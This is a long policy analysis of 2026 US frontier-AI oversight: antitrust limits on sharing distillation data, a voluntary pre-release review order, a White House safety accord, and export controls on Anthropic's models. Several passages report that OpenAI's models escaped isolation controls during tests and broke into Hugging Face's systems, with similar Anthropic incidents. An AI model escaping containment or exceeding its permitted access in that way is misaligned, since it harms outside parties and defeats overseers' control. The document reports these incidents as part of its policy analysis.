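Legal doubts may matter more when AI companies want to share information with each other. The main dispute concerns distillation by foreign companies. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed evidence that Chinese developers were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable, a more restricted model than Mythos Preview, while developing Kimi K3. The copying is a security problem as well as a commercial one, because the original model's safeguards do not reliably carry over to the copy, and nobody can withdraw the copy's weights once they are published.

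A company acting alone has limited power to stop this. Suppose five companies offer comparable models and each would catch a copier 90% of the time. If the attempts were independent, a copier that tried all five would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting past at least one. If the first company to catch the copier warned the others and they all blocked it, the chance would fall to 10%. Real copiers can open new accounts, so sharing would probably help less. The Center for a New American Security has suggested that companies exchange account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts.

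The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for such an exchange. This industry body's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it has already organized some information sharing among them. But SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller company. A copier could target one of these companies instead if that company's model was good enough.

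Just Security blames fear of antitrust law for the lack of a joint response. It cites testimony by Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission made matters worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask the agencies for advice on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months, and a researcher who discovers that the same trick works on several companies' models may need to contact a competitor that day.

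The Internet Governance Project, by contrast, calls the antitrust barrier a myth. Just Security partly agrees, saying that existing law presumably allows some sharing about AI security risks but that uncertainty still deters companies. It notes that the agencies issued a statement in 2014 to reassure companies about sharing cybersecurity information, but companies remained unsure, so Congress passed the 2015 law.

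The two sides disagree more about what companies would do if the law were clearer than about the law itself. The Internet Governance Project is probably right that companies face little legal risk when they simply exchange information about suspicious accounts. Its argument is weaker when companies want to act together. For example, several developers might agree to limit access to their newest models for a few months so that copiers could not reach any of them. Antitrust lawyers could see this as competitors restricting supply, which courts can treat as illegal whatever the motive.

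The evidence that fear of the law is the main obstacle comes largely from people with a stake in changing it. AI companies would gain from an exemption, and the people who wrote the Just Security article worked on their own legislative proposal before advising the sponsors of a current bill. Companies that distrust each other might also use antitrust law as an excuse not to share information. The article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may play a part. New guidance from the agencies would be an easy way to test this explanation. If companies still shared little after receiving it, fear of the law was probably not the main obstacle.

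The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which the authors support, would settle more of the question than guidance could. Schiff and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks introduced it in the Senate on July 23, with two sponsors from the House. It would protect companies that share information about certain serious risks, including distillation by China and three other countries, model theft, and help with biological or other weapons. It would also let companies agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address the risk, and the department could still ask a court to stop them. These conditions would make it harder to disguise a cartel as a safety measure, but they may also discourage companies that cannot predict whether a judge will believe them.

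### What sharing leaves out

Even if every AI company joined a well-run clearinghouse, developers would still decide whether and when to release their models. A company could report thousands of flaws and release the model that found them the same day, before maintainers had patched any. The clearinghouse could warn operators but could not delay the release. The Schiff-Banks bill would allow companies to delay releases together but would not require any of them to.

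AI companies would not have to share anything. They have a commercial reason to report software vulnerabilities their models find, since doing so advertises what the models can do. They have less reason to tell others that criminals used their model or that someone got past its safeguards. Extending the programs would therefore probably bring in plenty of information about other people's software but less about the AI companies' own failures. In November a federal AI task force discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), but it adopted no rule.

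OpenAI said that in July its models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2015 law covers the technical traces of such an attack, which could help other companies check their own systems. But it would not require OpenAI to explain why its controls failed, and that explanation would be more useful for preventing another escape.

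Information sharing helps least with dangers outside computer security. When a model finds a software flaw, the software's maker can write a patch and operators can install it within days. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, there is no comparable fix, and a vaccine may take months or years. Developers could still warn each other about a dangerous customer or a jailbreak that unlocks such help, and the Schiff-Banks bill would protect them when they did. But most of the protection against such dangers would have to come from the model's safeguards and from limits on who can use it.

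## The voluntary review adopted in June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, combines parts of both proposals. Government testers can get a model early, as they would under the bills in Congress. Selected companies then get it before the public to find and fix flaws in their own systems, much as Anthropic's partners did in April. The clearinghouse coordinates the repairs. But developers may decline the review, and they still decide what to release and when.

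### What the order says

The review takes up one section of the order. In that section, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for giving the government access.

The NSA's director decides how well a model must do on the benchmark to count as a "covered frontier model", in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The commerce secretary has a say in the design of the whole process but is not listed as someone to consult on this decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision.

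Secrecy is useful because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to pass or fail them, but it also means that a company may learn that its model is covered without learning why. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the review.

A developer can ask whether the framework covers a model it is still building. If it does, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days before supplying it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

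Under the order, the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to selected partners, though much of the press coverage describes them as a period before public release. A developer that gave the government a model on March 1 could supply it to chosen banks and software makers on March 31, and to everyone else on April 1 or in May. The order does not say how long the partners should have the model before the public does, although they need that time to patch their systems.

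Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could comply with the order by giving testers access for a single afternoon. Warner's bill would require access at least 21 days before release. The order does not specify what should happen if a model does alarmingly well on the benchmark. It is more careful than Warner's bill in one respect, because it calls for rules on how officials may use the model and must protect it.

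To reassure the industry, the drafters ended the section with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An official therefore could not cite the review as legal authority to block a release. But the disclaimer does not forbid licensing under some other law, and the order's general provisions leave every agency's existing powers intact. Those provisions also state that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt coerced could not use the disclaimer as grounds to sue.

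### From 90 days to 30

The draft that Trump refused to sign in May allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. BGR found only one other notable change, which routed the Commerce Department's part through the secretary instead of directly through the head of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who used to be Vice President Vance's lawyer, thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document.

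He is right that the structure survived, but the shorter period matters to a company planning a launch. It probably matters less to the testers. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours for a run on AISI's hardest simulated network. At that rate, 29 runs would take less than 19 days even one after another, and testers can run them in parallel. Reading the transcripts would take longer. A later start also means that testers see something closer to the finished model. The shorter period would matter more if officials wanted to test for biological risks, because some of those experiments involve people working in laboratories, but the order does not ask officials to test for those risks.

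### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI was already testing unreleased models when Trump signed the order. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, when Biden was president. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation.

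The agreements cover more than the June order does. CAISI can test for any ability that bears on national security, and it can keep assessing a model after release, when users may have found ways to get more out of it. NIST says that evaluators from across the government may take part, that the agreements allow tests in classified settings, and that the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts, gives regular feedback.

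NIST's announcement does not make clear how much the agreements require of developers. It does not specify a minimum period of access, whether developers must submit every major model, or any consequence if CAISI finds something dangerous. The only stated result is "voluntary product improvements".

Outsiders can also no longer see most of the findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order. CAISI still published its findings on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so the pause seems to have affected American models most.

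It is unclear how the agreements fit with the new review. In May NIST described CAISI as the industry's primary government contact for testing. The order, issued four weeks later, did not mention CAISI by name and gave the main decision to the NSA. In August no single official was yet in charge of dealing with AI companies, and the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary shared the work, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

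### The August framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the agencies had met their deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Google among the companies taking part. Attending a meeting does not commit a company to submit its models, and the government has not said which companies have agreed to do so.

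The administration decided not to publish the framework. The order makes only the benchmark and the threshold secret, so officials could have released the rest. The White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Outsiders therefore do not know the rules on confidentiality or how officials and developers pick the trusted partners. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

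*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one important leaked term: three people familiar with the policy said that it exempts open-weight models. The article notes that open models do not yet match the best American closed ones, which may explain the exemption. But AISI estimated in July that two recent open models were only four to seven months behind. Under the framework, an American developer could publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April without being asked to submit it for review first. Defenders would have had some months to prepare by then, but review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

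Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocates urged Trump to release the framework. It was still unpublished a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House to explain the criteria it used to judge models.

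The critics have the stronger argument. Publishing the benchmark tasks would help developers game them, but publishing the procedure for choosing partners carries little such risk. Early access to a leading model is commercially valuable, and a bank left off the list would reasonably want to know how its competitor was chosen.

### Releases that a review affected

By early August, public information linked three groups of releases to government scrutiny. In June, officials used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company strengthened their security. Export controls are a legal power separate from the voluntary review.

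OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes closer to what the order describes. At the end of June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release to a small number of trusted partners, and 高 reports that officials approved access case by case. The public release followed on July 9, so the restricted period lasted about two weeks at most. Still, officials seem to have had more control over the list of partners than the order's language about working together implies. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini's article mentions no resulting change or delay.

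All of these releases happened before the agencies finished the framework, so they show how officials behaved without written rules but not whether the framework works. There is also no public count of the models the government has since reviewed under it, or of the problems testers found.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump agreed to a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI. Meta and Nvidia are not among the five developers with announced CAISI testing agreements. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord.

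Duball summarizes the four parts of the commitments in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company will adopt internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It will give an internal team enough authority to keep the models from hacking into systems without permission. An outside auditor will assess the company, and an independent board committee will review reports on how well the controls work.

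Two of these commitments cover matters the June order leaves out. Internal controls apply to a model before its developer offers it to anyone. The companies had recent reasons to want them, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during internal tests in July and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. The commitment to watch for misbehavior covers more than a benchmark of hacking skill does, because a model can be very good at hacking and still not break into computers without permission.

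The accord has no announced means of enforcement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

The original commitments also lacked dates. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 the task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, agreed on deadlines with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to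 ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

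The deadlines are close, so outsiders will soon be able to check easily whether a company has named an auditor or published a roadmap. The quality of the work will be harder to judge, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also have little to measure at first, since the minimum standards come a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The standards are internal, so one company's minimum could be much lower than another's.

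### Auditors and government testers

The auditor's job differs from a government tester's, although press accounts sometimes treat the auditor as a substitute for government review. A government tester tries to find out what a model can do, for example by having it attack a simulated network. The tester could show that the model can take over a network without learning that the developer's managers had ignored a warning about it. An auditor usually checks whether a company has the controls it says it has and whether staff follow them, and could confirm that every required test took place without knowing whether the tests were any good.

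That second problem may already have occurred. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. The NSA's benchmark would not have revealed this, but an auditor who could read internal messages and interview staff might have. The auditor could also have kept monitoring the company after the government's 30 days ended.

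The company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that delivers an unwelcome report may lose the next contract. Auditors of company accounts have the same conflict of interest, but securities law sets rules for them and punishes some of their failures. The December list omits the ban on results-based fees and the reporting deadline in Anthropic's draft bill, and it does not require the auditor to report anything to the government or the public.

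Auditors also lack the secret information that makes the NSA useful. An outside firm may know how to check a developer's security but not which power companies a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into. Government testers do not depend on the developer for income, but they do depend on it for access, so under a voluntary system they have some reason to avoid offending it. The two kinds of examiner would work best if each could see the other's results, but neither the order nor the December commitments provide for that.

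### What a company loses by declining

The June review is voluntary in the sense that a company may refuse it without breaking a law. The order sets no fine for refusing and does not make government contracts depend on taking part, although officials had considered such a condition in the spring. A company that refused would lose its say in the choice of partners and might have to plan a launch without knowing whether its model was covered.

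The larger risk comes from government powers outside the order. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the arrangement "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The export controls on Anthropic's models support her view, because they came ten days after the order, which had disclaimed any licensing requirement. A company deciding whether to cooperate knows that the government can act against it in other ways.

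How much that threat matters depends on the cost of cooperating. Suppose the review would delay a launch by *d* days, and a forced withdrawal would keep the model off the market for *L* days. A company that cared only about time on the market would accept the review if refusing raised the chance of a withdrawal by more than

*d* / *L*.

If a withdrawal would last 60 days, a developer should the accept a 30-day review delay only if refusing would raise the risk of withdrawal by more than 50 percentage points. But much of the review can take place while the developer finishes its own tests. If this reduces the delay to three days, an added risk of more than 5 points is enough. On this basis, a 90-day delay would never have been worth accepting, even if refusing made withdrawal certain. Cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 therefore gave companies less to object to and made even a weak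 threat of withdrawal more effective.

The calculation leaves out how much refusing adds to the risk, and there is little public evidence on that. Cooperation does not guarantee protection from government action, since officials forced Anthropic's models off the market even though the company had had a testing agreement with the government since 2024. There appears to be no public case of a leading developer refusing a review, so nobody outside the government can say how officials would respond.

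The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) goes further than Ji and argues that the secret thresholds and the 30-day period together create a "de facto gating mechanism". This seems too strong for the framework itself, which gives officials no way to keep a model from the public after the 30 days. It better describes what happened to GPT-5.6, when officials decided who could use the model. For the few companies at the frontier, the review is best described as legally voluntary but hard to refuse in practice. The framework exempts open-weight models from the review.

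The accord is easier to ignore, since a company that missed a deadline would mostly risk embarrassment and the president's anger. It could also face trouble in court, where people suing it could cite the broken public promise. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack.

### A foundation for binding rules or a place to stop

Supporters and opponents of regulation have both predicted that the review will not stay voluntary. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) told clients that the order could be a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Cooksey reported that people in the industry feared the same outcome. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said of the September accord that "this is a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether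 to make it binding.

The practical argument for this view is that a required review takes time to prepare. The June order makes agencies develop a benchmark, decide how to protect developers' secrets and gain experience handling unreleased models. Once they have done so, Congress could make participation compulsory with a fairly short law.

Others think the government should go no further than voluntary review. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order as a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The leading developers already let the government test their models, so a legal duty might add delay and paperwork without giving testers much more. A statute is also slow to change. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that advances in technology had made an earlier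 House report on AI obsolete, and the same could happen to a law. Trump still opposes federal legislation, Duball reports.

This argument relies on the companies' continued cooperation. Developers with something to hide have the most reason to decline, and even a well-meaning company may cut its testing short to keep up with a competitor. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The government could make a better case for keeping the review voluntary if it published how many models it had reviewed and what changed as a result. Even BGR, which considers the voluntary framework workable, calls it a "starting point".

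The order may still be a weaker basis for required review than either side assumes. A secret threshold can work when compliance is voluntary, but a company facing a fine or a blocked release would need to know the rule and have some way to dispute the result. The agencies would have to rewrite much of the framework to provide both. Of the main bills in Congress, only Warner's would have the NSA conduct the review. The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would place their systems in the Commerce Department, whose testing center the June order does not name.

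## Whether the government can stop a release without a new law

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic tested whether the government could take a model off the market under existing law. Anthropic had released the model in two versions on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. By midnight on June 12, the company had switched off both versions for all customers worldwide.

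### The June 12 directive

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in News Times and based on a copy of the letter. Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer that sued over the directive.

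Lutnick did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

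*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. Every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

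Another weakness in the government's case is that it has not published an assessment showing what alarmed it. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the directive rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was the part of the department that made such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts may both be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have one bad gap.

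The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

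There appears to be no public figure for the revenue Anthropic lost. The ban also affected partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software, who lost access to it for two weeks, and programmers who use Fable 5, who now have more harmless requests blocked. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the ban cut the chance of Anthropic selling shares to the public before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, but did not lower the company's likely market value. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business.

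### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. The company expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer. On June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

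Accounts differ on who chose those companies. OpenAI said publicly only that their participation had been "shared with the government" (Fortune, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the government was approving customers one at a time. The memo is probably more reliable, since Altman wrote it for people who had to carry out the launch.

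CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer its questions. In early July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light for the public launch. A White House official disputed the term, saying "no such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier, according to speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

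No statute required OpenAI to wait, so the official was right about the law. But in July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. OpenAI said it accepted the limits because they were the fastest route to a wider release. It also said such a process should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from defenders.

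### How export control can reach a model on a server

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the sale of goods, software and technology abroad for security reasons. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law also treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Officials can impose a license requirement on a single company through a confidential "is informed" letter, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never as broadly as in the Anthropic directive.

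Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, which makes it a strange basis for an order that also barred a programmer in Norway. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps that this second law requires. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that this kind of letter did not need one.

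It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. The law fits model weights best because they are the technology itself. But when a customer in France asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server. Rozenshtein points out that controls on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the problem.

The model's answers might count as controlled technology if they explained how to build regulated hacking tools. That could justify blocking those answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model, including answers unrelated to hacking.

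Earlier decisions by the bureau make it hard to argue the remaining possibility, that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2009 bureau opinion that a cloud provider is not the exporter when customers use its computers to produce controlled technology and send it abroad. In 2016 the bureau said that technology counts as released only when it is revealed, and a person chatting with Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because current law does not cover it.

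The department could answer that access reveals something, because a foreign developer can copy much of a model's skill by distillation. A Harvard Law Review piece argues that this is unpersuasive. The deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work out the original code from it. The comparison isn't exact, since Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale. Still, the department's legal position seems weak for ordinary customers and much stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights.

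Loveless sets out the case for the directive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long covered software and know-how, and if officials believe that a jailbreak gives foreigners a cyberweapon, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the evidence later. This is a good reason for a fast procedure, but it does not settle whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

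Even if the courts accepted the department's theory, export control would work poorly as a general system for approving releases. It kept Fable 5 from Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises companies to identify those users. Once a developer can do this reliably, a directive like Lutnick's would leave a dangerous model available to every American, including criminals. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that an American could forward the model's answers to someone abroad.

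The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so the government would probably have to act before a developer published an open-weight model's files. Export law doesn't specify which tests a model should pass, and developers therefore can't know in advance whether a release will lead to another letter.

### Other powers the president might use

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so the act may cover online access more easily than export law does. But Congress barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", and a model and its answers arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review. A related order from 2019 protects American communications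 networks from foreign adversaries, but it concerns technology coming into the country, so officials would have to apply it in the opposite direction to stop an American product from leaving.

The arms export rules cover weapons and their technical data. R Street argues that a general-purpose AI service with hundreds of millions of users is neither. A model built specifically to attack military networks might be covered.

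The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies even to companies without foreign customers. It lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders, and to give the government information about their industry. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the information power to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one, which could give the government notice of a new model. A priority contract might also give the military early access.

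Stopping a public release under this act would be much harder. The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and a bold government lawyer might argue that this includes reserving a model for defense. But Congress wrote the act to get things made and delivered, so a judge would probably want clearer language before reading it as a power to keep a finished product from the public.

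The government can also refuse to do business with a company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk would have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not blocked the sanctions. Such a refusal puts strong pressure on a company with federal customers, but it does not forbid the company to sell to anyone else.

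None of these statutes clearly allows officials to stop a developer from releasing a model to Americans.

### Whether releasing a model is protected speech

A clear statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government required a license to publish strong encryption software abroad, and a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, sued with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court decided again. Other appeals courts soon agreed that computer code can be speech, but they let the government regulate what code does when it runs.

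An open-weight release looks most like the encryption cases, because the developer publishes something that researchers can study. But no one reads billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, and most people download them to run the model. A model that stays on the developer's servers looks more like a service, though its answers are words and the Constitution also protects people's right to receive information. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

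If a release is speech, an approval requirement could be a prior restraint, a government ban imposed before publication. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Court held that a censor must either grant a license or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor has to prove that the film is unprotected.

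Under those rules, a law that kept a model off the market until an agency approved it, with no deadline for the decision, would be hard to defend. Warner's 21-day wait would be easier to defend because it ends automatically. Senate talks on letting companies challenge a block in court left open who would have to sue. Under *Freedman*, the government would have to.

The government would reply that it is judging what a model can do, regardless of the opinions the model expresses. Courts usually apply an easier test to such rules, asking whether they serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The government's argument is convincing for a rule against helping strangers break into computers, but it gets weaker as officials help decide which questions a model will refuse. speechmap describes Fable 5's new safeguards as the first government-negotiated speech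 boundary in a frontier model. The new classifier targets a hacking technique, but it also blocks some ordinary debugging, and the public had no say in how much.

EFF objects that the government did not restrict other models with similar hacking skills, which suggests that the controls on Anthropic were arbitrary or another attempt to punish the company. If security was the reason, GPT-5.5 should have faced the same controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to that suspicion by celebrating the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. But officials restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, so Anthropic was no longer the only target by the end of June.

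The court order blocking the Pentagon's sanctions is the most relevant ruling of 2026. It is a preliminary injunction, which lasts only while the case continues. The case is about government contracts, and the court didn't decide whether officials may stop a release.

### Notice, reasons and a day in court

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without due process of law, which normally means telling a company what it has done wrong and hearing its answer. Judges decide how much process is due by weighing the company's loss, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act. In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterward, as when a city destroys spoiled meat before its owner can object.

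Lutnick's department could have argued that a newly discovered jailbreak was such an emergency. An emergency would excuse the lack of warning on June 12, but hardly the lack of written reasons in the following days. The risk of a mistake was high because the facts were technical and disputed. A short written explanation would have let Anthropic show sooner that other models could do the same thing, or fix the problem if the other models could not. Spencer Fane notes that the June 30 letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department imposes the controls again.

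A court challenge would also be difficult. The 2018 law exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to sue federal agencies. A challenger would therefore have to argue that officials went beyond the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the US government on June 23 over its export controls on the model. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of going beyond what the export law and other statutes allow. The controls were gone a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court appears to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

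The same thing can happen in longer disputes. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), a case about computer files for 3-D printed guns, the government argued that the speech claims were moot because the agency being sued no longer controlled the files' export. If officials can lift a restriction before a judge rules, they can use the same power again without having to defend it in court.

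A request like the one to OpenAI is even harder to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. OpenAI could have tried to show that it faced such a threat, but it described its cooperation as voluntary. A lawsuit could also last two years, so a company hoping to launch within two weeks has little reason to sue.

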